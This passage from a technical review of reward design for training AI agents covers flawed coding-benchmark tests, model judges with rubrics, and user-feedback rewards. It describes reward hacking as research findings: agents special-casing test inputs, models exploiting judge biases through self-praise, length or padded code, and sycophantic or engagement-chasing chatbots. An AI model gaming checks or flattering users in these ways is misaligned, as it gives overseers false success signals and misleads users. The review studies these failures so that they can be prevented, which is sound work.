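Unclear instructions are fairly easy to spot, but mismatched tests are harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover. Even in the last row, about a quarter of the tasks that the judge approves as having matching tests don't have them. The recall figures for matching tests are all multiples of 1/47, which suggests that only 47 tasks in the benchmark had matching tests, so differences of a few points mean little.

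The team then sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them. Badly specified tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. A designer who reads a zero success rate as a sign of difficulty may therefore be collecting tasks that no one could solve as written. Compared with training on the unfiltered tasks, training on the filtered ones gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

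OpenAI found the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, even though it had created that benchmark by having three experts check every task. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one implementation. For example, one task asks for Python type hints to appear in diagrams, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. The original change for one of these tasks fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one.

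The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model often failed. The flawed tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the unaudited tasks may contain more.

Flawed tests don't always stop a model from passing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. If a training set contained tasks like this, it would reward agents for remembering the project's history.

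OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice after a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that let incomplete fixes through. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the automated pipeline found it in 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of it is broken, they must be passing at least about a tenth of the tasks despite those tasks being broken. The Qwen Team measured part of the benefit of its filter on this benchmark, which makes that result somewhat harder to interpret.

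### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

The audits concern tests that don't correctly check what they were written to check. Even a test suite without this flaw can pass work that nobody wants to merge.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes by five AI models. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they either accepted it or requested revisions. To see how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of those.

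METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this. Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and, in some cases, failure to fix the reported problem. Only the last two concern whether the program works, but if the designer wants mergeable code, a working but badly written fix also counts as a false positive.

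Several features of the study limit what it shows about agents. The models had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had no automated style checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier on the models. The better agents available now don't remove the problem for reward designers, because a reward built from these tests would still score a rejected change as highly as an accepted one.

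METR had earlier studied what a change needs, beyond passing tests, to be usable. It ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none ready to merge. The table compares the changes that failed the tests with those that passed.

| Problem found on review | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
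|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only four changes passed the tests, which is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible. Passing the tests is associated with a working core function and has no clear relation to anything else in the table. A reward based on these tests would give the agent little reason to improve the rest. The reviewers estimated that a passing change still needed 26 minutes of work, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task.

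METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid one in 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions. The results differ partly because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and partly because METR required changes to be good enough to merge as well as correct. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be close to one in five.

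Stricter checks are possible. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which open-source maintainers define what "mergeable" means for their own projects and combine tests with rubrics. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that the benchmark's false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 tasks would take 400,000 hours, about 30 times as long as having an engineer review every attempt in the imagined training run.

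### Whether a noisy check can still teach

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors in a check merely slow learning down or can reverse it. Their answer depends on one number, the chance that a good attempt passes minus the chance that a bad one does:

$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})$$

The check in the example has $J = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. In a simplified model of group training, the share $p$ of attempts that are bad changes at the rate

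$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is above zero, bad attempts die out. If it is zero, the check is no better than a coin toss and the agent drifts. If it is negative, bad attempts take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward, they saw the change of direction at $J = 0$.

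The formula also implies that the check's errors slow learning more on harder tasks. Compared with a perfect check, the example check slows learning by about 23% when 30% of attempts are good, and by about half when 5% are. If no attempt is ever good, $p = 1$ and the right-hand side is zero, so learning can't start even with a perfect check.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) is the most direct defence of noisy rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. When they inverted every result in 20% of the groups, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training on uncorrupted results, and at 30% it was two points lower. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty, which at 20% ranged from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40% the score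 fell substantially.

The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. At an error rate of 10%, inverting the rewards for whole groups of attempts gave a best score of 0.891, against 0.900 with clean rewards. Inverting them for single attempts gave 0.864. Inverting whole groups reverses the training signal in 10% of them and leaves the rest correct, whereas inverting single attempts puts at least one error in 57% of groups of eight. The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. A 30-billion-parameter model led to a best score of 0.871, and a 4-billion-parameter one to only 0.704.

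These experiments drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a real test suite has the same gap every time, and the agent can find it. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments leave out such persistent gaps. Gupta and Joshi argue that the difference between newly drawn and persistent errors explains most of the apparent conflict in the literature, as four of the experiments they survey illustrate.

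| Error in the check | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random: reversed rewards on 40% of questions | 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
| Weak tests whose gaps the model did not learn to use | Training reward 8.4 points too high, almost no change in accuracy on new problems |
| Answer keys containing the model's own typical mistakes | 1.5 points lost with 10% of keys wrong, 9.8 with all of them wrong |
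| A pass for any answer containing the word "python" | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with clean rewards |

The last check is artificial, but it shows how much it matters whether the agent can produce the trigger. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The weak tests in the second row also did no lasting harm over 800 training steps, which is good evidence that an ordinary gap in coverage isn't always a serious problem. The risk is greater with a coding agent that can read the tests, as in Result A, because it can see where the gaps are.

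A noisy check can therefore still be used to train an agent if it favours good attempts over bad ones, the agent sometimes succeeds, and no bad approach passes reliably. Even then, the final result may be worse. Rad and colleagues predict that random errors only slow training, but this assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a study with a fixed budget and such a penalty, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The effect also depends on the model. The first row of the table comes from a Qwen model, and in the same study a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

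That dependence is a serious weakness in the evidence. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One older Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 it gained from correct ones, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but an experiment on such a model could make a bad check look harmless. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. The Qwen Team's filtering experiment comes close, but it compares two sets of tasks without measuring the error rates of either.

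### Measuring the errors and correcting for them

If a designer knows a check's error rates, the training algorithm can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat false positives and false negatives as separate rates and test two corrections. The first needs both rates. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed reward and divides the result by $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. If both rates are 0.1, a pass becomes $(1 - 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125$ and a fail becomes $-0.125$, so a good attempt averages 1 and a bad one averages 0. When $J$ is small, the division magnifies the noise. The second correction needs only the false-negative rate and was more stable under heavy noise. Cai and colleagues estimate that rate during training by sending some of the rejected answers to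 a second, model-based verifier.

Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, corrections of this kind gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. The correction based on false negatives failed on answer keys that repeated the model's mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against an error that the agent can trigger at will.

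Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training, because those attempts change. In one study, a verifier that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

On hard tasks, the best place to start is a sample of passing attempts. In the example with 5% good attempts, about 68 of 100 passes would be bad, and an engineer could review all 100 in about 17 hours at ten minutes each. A sample of 100 failures would contain fewer than one good attempt on average, which is too few to measure false negatives. To find false negatives, the designer can write several correct solutions in different styles and see which ones the tests reject.

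Errors often cluster in a few tasks. In one study of short Python problems, an audit of 16 attempts per task predicted where the tests would pass wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives. The repaired tests also need checking. When researchers had language models write replacement tests for larger projects, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the developers' own fix. Running step 4 of the pipeline again would catch that fault.

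## Scoring what tests cannot see with rubrics and model judges

The tests for the date export can't detect that the agent rewrote 40 files or asked five needless questions in producing Result C. METR's maintainers rejected many working changes for similar reasons, such as poor code quality. To make the reward account for these problems, a designer can use a rubric, with a language model as the judge.

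### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic method. Each task $x$ has its own criteria, and criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$. A model judge reads the attempt $\hat{y}$ and returns $c_j = 1$ if it meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

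They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A pitfall is a likely mistake, worded so that avoiding it earns the credit. A rubric for the date export might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the cause of the wrong dates | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes only the files the repair needs | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
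| Asks only questions whose answers it needs | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids special-casing the test inputs | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.42** | **1.00** | **0.58** |

Most users would choose this order, but it depends on correct verdicts from the judge. If the judge wrongly marks Result A as having fixed the cause, A's reward rises to 0.73 and exceeds C's. If the judge also misses the special-casing, A ties with B.

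The designer can instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights but makes it harder to see why an attempt got its score.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics from reference answers, with seven or eight criteria per question on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours.

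### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment they compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
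| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric alone improved results by about eight points over the plain score, and using both improved them by twelve. In the main experiments, rubrics outperformed the plain score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

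GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the trained model's gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key. None of the experiments involved agents.

### When the judge is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model can exploit such a judge. They trained a similar Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and had three frontier models check the judges' verdicts. On medical answers from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with this panel on 17% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 8%.

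Training made the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, much less reliable. At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria that each judge had just begun to credit. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new credits early in training and 65% by the end. For the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. This supports Gupta and Joshi's advice to remeasure error rates at the end of training.

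The judges gave undeserved credit in three ways. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related claim or a mention of the right topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, though the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes. Splitting a criterion such as "fixes the cause and adds a test" into two can reduce the first kind of mistake.

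Strong judges cost more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a judge costing 20 times as much only for periodic checks. On medical questions, the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the expensive judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the expensive judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Because one score fell while the other rose, a constant difference in strictness can't fully explain the gap between the judges.

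Yang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to criteria that recur across questions, such as "well-organized". A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that credit on all of them. They leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. This raised late-training scores from the expensive judge by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but the science models still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks.

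*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases in a judge to see which shortcuts a model finds first. The reward rose by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when answers with the feature also tended to be good early in training. For this reason, a judge's bias toward long answers is probably easy to find, since longer answers often cover more of what the question needs.

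Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Real judges' biases are probably weaker than this bonus and mixed together, so the experiment is better evidence of how a bias does damage than of how much damage it usually does.

### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from. Frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training made answers 2.8 times as long. On a seven-point scale, it raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

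This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% went to correctness or to leaving something out. A designer can list the facts an answer should mention but can't easily list every way it could be bloated or subtly false, so adding material becomes the surest way to score.

However, the judges without the rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer, which probably widened the gap. The loss of conciseness is harder to dismiss because the answers became so much longer.

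The same imbalance makes some earlier results hard to interpret. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are poor at guessing which pitfalls matter. Alternatively, HealthBench may be unable to show much benefit, because about three-quarters of its own weight is also on criteria that reward presence. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training, in addition to countermeasures such as dropping criteria during training.

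For coding agents, a rubric that asks for tests, documentation, error handling and a clear summary would reward something like Result C. Rubrics tend to lack criteria like changing only the necessary files.

### A judge for web pages

Web pages need this kind of judgement because tests can't check whether a page looks right. In *The Verification Horizon*, a judge reads a page's source code and screenshots and scores each item on a checklist from 0 to 10. The Qwen Team tried this on 671 tasks with eight models. The checklists average about 26 items across six dimensions: function (38%), content (19%), visual quality (13%), layout (13%), user experience (9%) and technical quality (7%).

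That leaves two or three items per task for user experience, and they concern the people who will visit the page. The judge doesn't see how the agent worked with the person who requested the page, so an agent that asked five needless questions would lose no points.

The team compared the judge with human evaluations in two ways, using two different models as the judge.

| Judge | Correlation with the human ranking of the eight models | Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 28 | Agreement with people on single comparisons |
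|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 4 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.91 | 3 | 34–36% |

(The third column follows from a second correlation that the team reports.)

The paper doesn't define agreement or explain how it counts ties, so 34% to 41% may not be worse than a coin toss. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, which would be very unlikely if every comparison had a winner and the judge usually chose the wrong page. Comparisons where only one side declared a tie therefore probably count as disagreements. If that happened in 40% of comparisons, 41% agreement overall would mean a respectable 69% on the rest, but 34% would mean only 57%.

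Ranking models is much easier than judging single pages. If a judge preferred the better model's page on only 55% of tasks, and its errors were independent, it would still favour the better model overall more than 99% of the time over 671 tasks.

Averaging helps a training reward less, because group training compares only a few attempts at one task. As with tests, random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones, such as a preference for longer code. The attempts also come from one model, so they are likely to be more alike and harder to rank than pages from eight models. Agreement on single comparisons is therefore the better guide for choosing a reward, though ideally it would be measured on attempts by the model in training.

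The best judge depends on which figure is used. Qwen3.6-Max leads on the first measure by one pair of models, but agrees with people on over 800 fewer of the 15,698 individual comparisons. The team credits the rubric with improving agreement with people, but doesn't report results for a judge without one.

### Judging a page by using it

Screenshots can't show whether a form rejects a bad address or a menu opens. The Qwen Team therefore built an interactive judge, which works as follows:

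1. Software extracts a description of the page, including its buttons and the keys it responds to, and a model writes a checklist of critical and detailed requirements.
2. A planner model writes the full list of actions, such as clicks, scrolling and filling in forms.
3. A program carries out the actions in a live browser, recording the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
4. A judge model scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the checklist.

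Planning everything in advance takes less compute than letting an agent explore the page, and it prevents one wrong click from leading to another, but the plan can't adapt if the page does something unexpected. Coverage also matters, as the ratings of both tested models rose by about 15 points on an Elo-style scale when the planner could see the checklist.

The team trained agents with this judge and with two static judges, which were given only code and fixed screenshots. The interactive judge led to higher test scores and a stable output length. Under the static judges, the agents wrote more and more styling and JavaScript code, which raised their rewards. This is probably because a static judge has to infer from the code how a page behaves, while a recording shows whether a button works. Code that appears to open a menu can earn credit from a static judge even if the menu doesn't open,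 and a longer program offers more apparent evidence of working features.

The interactive judge still reads the source code, so extra code could influence it too. The stable length is encouraging, but it comes from one set of training runs.

In a separate experiment, the team generated four pages per task, used the interactive judge to select among them, and trained a model on the selected pages. The model's score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't test random selection or selection by a static judge for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

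Gathering evidence also helps judges of long written answers, but the benefit is easy to overstate. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to look up sources before choosing between two answers. On the paper's own test sets, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 58% for the best untrained judge without tools. But an existing judge model reached 68% without tools after training on the same data, and giving tools to the best untrained judge added only five points. On two outside benchmarks, the new judge averaged 78.5% and its nearest rival 78.1%.

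### Judging a whole repository

In some tasks, an agent must build a complete program from a written specification. Agents will organise the code differently, and it could take hundreds of tests to cover all the functions. For these tasks, the Qwen Team uses an evaluator agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the program, and gives a pass rate and an overall score.

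To measure the evaluator, the team collected up to four attempts at each of 104 tasks that already had test suites. It then compared the evaluator's overall scores with the test results while revising the instructions.

| Version | What the instructions addressed | Evaluator chose the attempt that did best on the tests | Rank agreement with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading code without running it | 57.9% | 0.379 |
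| 2 | Testing functions but not the whole program | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| 3 | Repairing the code before grading it, or excusing failed tests | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| 4 | Reading far more code than necessary | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| 5 | The same faults, with long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The last column is the share of pairs that the evaluator and the tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

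The team concludes that moderate detail helps and too much overwhelms the evaluator. The improvement up to version 4 is fairly clear, but the fall at version 5 is less certain, since it is large in one column and negligible in the other. What appears to be the same model scored 62.6% with version 4 in a separate comparison, and another Qwen model's results varied by about ten points between runs. It is safer to conclude only that the extra detail didn't help.

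Version 5 also added detail about how the evaluator should work, but not about what a good program does. It is therefore weak evidence against specific criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues' results favour criteria written for each task. Their rubrics with only the essential criteria also did slightly worse than full ones (34.9% compared with 37.2%). A reasonable approach is to describe the required outcomes in detail, one per criterion, and keep the procedure short.

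A criterion can still be too specific. A rubric that required one exact error message would fail Result B, just as the original test did. The criterion "The error tells the user which date is invalid" allows different wordings. A judge can check it but a simple text match can't, which is much of the reason for using a judge.

The best evaluator also depends on its use. If the designer only wants to select good examples for training, the evaluator mainly has to reject bad ones, even if it also rejects some good ones. An evaluator used as a reward in reinforcement learning has to rank attempts correctly and spread out their scores. If it gives every flawed program a 2, each score may be justified, but the agent learns nothing from a group of identical scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro was worse than Qwen 3.7 Plus at choosing the best attempt (54.5% compared with 67.3%), but the attempts it rated 8 or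 higher did slightly better on the tests than those Qwen rated 8 or higher.

So far, the team has reported results from using the evaluator as a filter. Training on 9,139 attempts that passed the filter raised a model's score from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised it to 21.6, so the filter accounts for about two of the twelve points gained. Training on all 19,050 attempts raised it to 24.8 but took more computing.

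### What to leave to a judge

A judge improves fidelity by covering parts of the goal that tests miss, but its verdicts are less verifiable. They also cost more, and a judge can give the same evidence different scores. When the Qwen Team had its interactive judge score the same recordings from 300 tasks five times, one model's rating varied by 26 points, while the gap between the two models compared was only about 40.

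Better judges will help only up to a point. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of frontier models with medical and science experts. Each model scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts, roughly the same as the agreement between experts. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the criteria, so a stronger model may not remove it.

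It therefore makes sense to use the judge only for what simpler checks can't settle. In the date example, tests with unseen dates can check the repair, and a script can count the changed files. The judge has to decide whether 40 files were too many and whether each question was necessary, so it needs the trajectory as well as the finished code. Rubrics can also add to a check that already works. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes mathematical rubrics that penalise false reasoning steps even when the final answer is right.

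Even a judge that operates the page cannot assess every quality. The Qwen Team reports that some things people notice at a glance are hard for its evaluators to assess, such as smooth animation, comfortable visual hierarchy and responsive feedback.

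## Using people's reactions, edits and replies as reward

Someone using a web page will notice a jerky animation that a model judge misses, and a developer who opens an exported file can see whether the dates are right. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they want, while every other verifier has to guess. Users also make these judgements during ordinary use, with no extra work. But they seldom state them outright, so the designer has to infer them from signals such as a reaction, a reply, or whether the user keeps or undoes an edit. Where real users are scarce, designers can simulate them with language models.

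### Four things a user signal may show

A signal may show that the user likes the reply now, will keep using the product, approves of the result on reflection, or is better off. Result A, which special-cased the test inputs and left the date bug in place, could earn credit for the first three.

| What the signal may show | Typical evidence | How Result A could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the reply now | A heart or a thumbs-up | The tests pass and the summary is friendly |
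| Continuing to use the product | Another message, or a visit the next day | The dates are still wrong, so the user asks again |
| Approving on reflection | A rating after review, or an edit kept for a month | The user reads the change but misses the special-casing |
| Being better off | Correct dates in every exported file | It can't, because the bug is still there |

The signal in the last row is closest to the goal but slowest to observe. A user can react with a heart within seconds, while a wrong date may go unnoticed until someone else opens the file weeks later. It is therefore tempting to train on the signals in the first two rows and hope that they predict the others.

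### Why people keep using what they do not value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give an example of how people's behavior can mislead others about what they want. A party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, so the host refills it, but the guest may have wanted the host to take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been the right choice.

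Their model splits a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability $q$. Otherwise, all further items are worth nothing to it. With probability $p$, the impulsive self moves on to the next item regardless. The thoughtful self can decide whether to leave only when the impulsive self doesn't move on. The model also subtracts $W$ from the value of each item, where $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

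The user therefore sees $1/(1-q)$ wanted items on average, followed by $p/(1-p)$ unwanted ones. If a wanted item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, the net value of a visit is

$$\frac{\bar{v}}{1-q} - W\left(\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The table works this out for $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Platform | $q$ | $p$ | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
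| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| More worth seeing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 29 | −9 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits would see the second and third versions as similar improvements, although one doubles the value to the user and the other nearly eliminates it. In the fourth version, the thoughtful self expects visits to leave the user worse off and stops opening the platform, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, but it wrongly assumes that what people do shows what they want.

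There is evidence from Twitter of a gap between what people engage with and what they prefer. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and earlier experiments found that this increased the time people spent on the site. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 users about the algorithm's top ten tweets for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by what users said they valued reduced the anger but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

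An agent trained on engagement writes the content that users respond to, so it is in the same position as people who post on platforms that rank by engagement. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete under this kind of ranking by adding attention-grabbing tricks. If all users are alike, creators add tricks until their content has no value to users, so random recommendations serve users better as long as ordinary content has some value to them. With two types of user, either engagement-based ranking or random recommendations can serve users better.

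### Satisfaction and benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a user's considered judgement as what the user really wants. That judgement can also be wrong, particularly when the system being judged has influenced it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied the effects of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up a sycophantic version to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another version to endorse them less often. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less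 willing to repair the relationship.

It is less certain that these people were worse off. The study measured intentions, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A second experiment used written scenarios in which a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on self-judgement and willingness to repair were larger there, at 62% and 28%, and people again preferred the sycophantic answer.

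Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

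Some users who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives later regretted it, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had liked the replies at first but disapproved of them on reflection, so a delayed rating might have caught the problem. It would have missed another group, who adopted false beliefs that the AI had endorsed and then filed documents, ended relationships or moved home. Most of them still held the beliefs. The researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so these cases don't show how common regret is.

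### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To choose one, they checked which first-day reactions predicted whether a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days later. A ten-percentage-point rise in the rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs.

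The heart therefore measured liking, and the team chose it because it predicted continued use. The link is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot probably both send hearts and come back. A rise of ten percentage points is also enormous when users send hearts for only about 0.1% of messages.

Because hearts are so rare, the team built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had one. They used it to train a small language model, called P[Love], as a reward model that estimates the chance of a heart from a reply and up to ten turns of conversation. Given one reply that had earned a heart and one that hadn't, P[Love] scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly for hearts, so the correlation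 doesn't show that the score would stay accurate once a model was trained to raise it.

P[Love] gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, and it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. The team considered it useful mainly for tone.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, 0.3 on a safety reward, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

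| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 replies to 110 and 128. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person may have sent many. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

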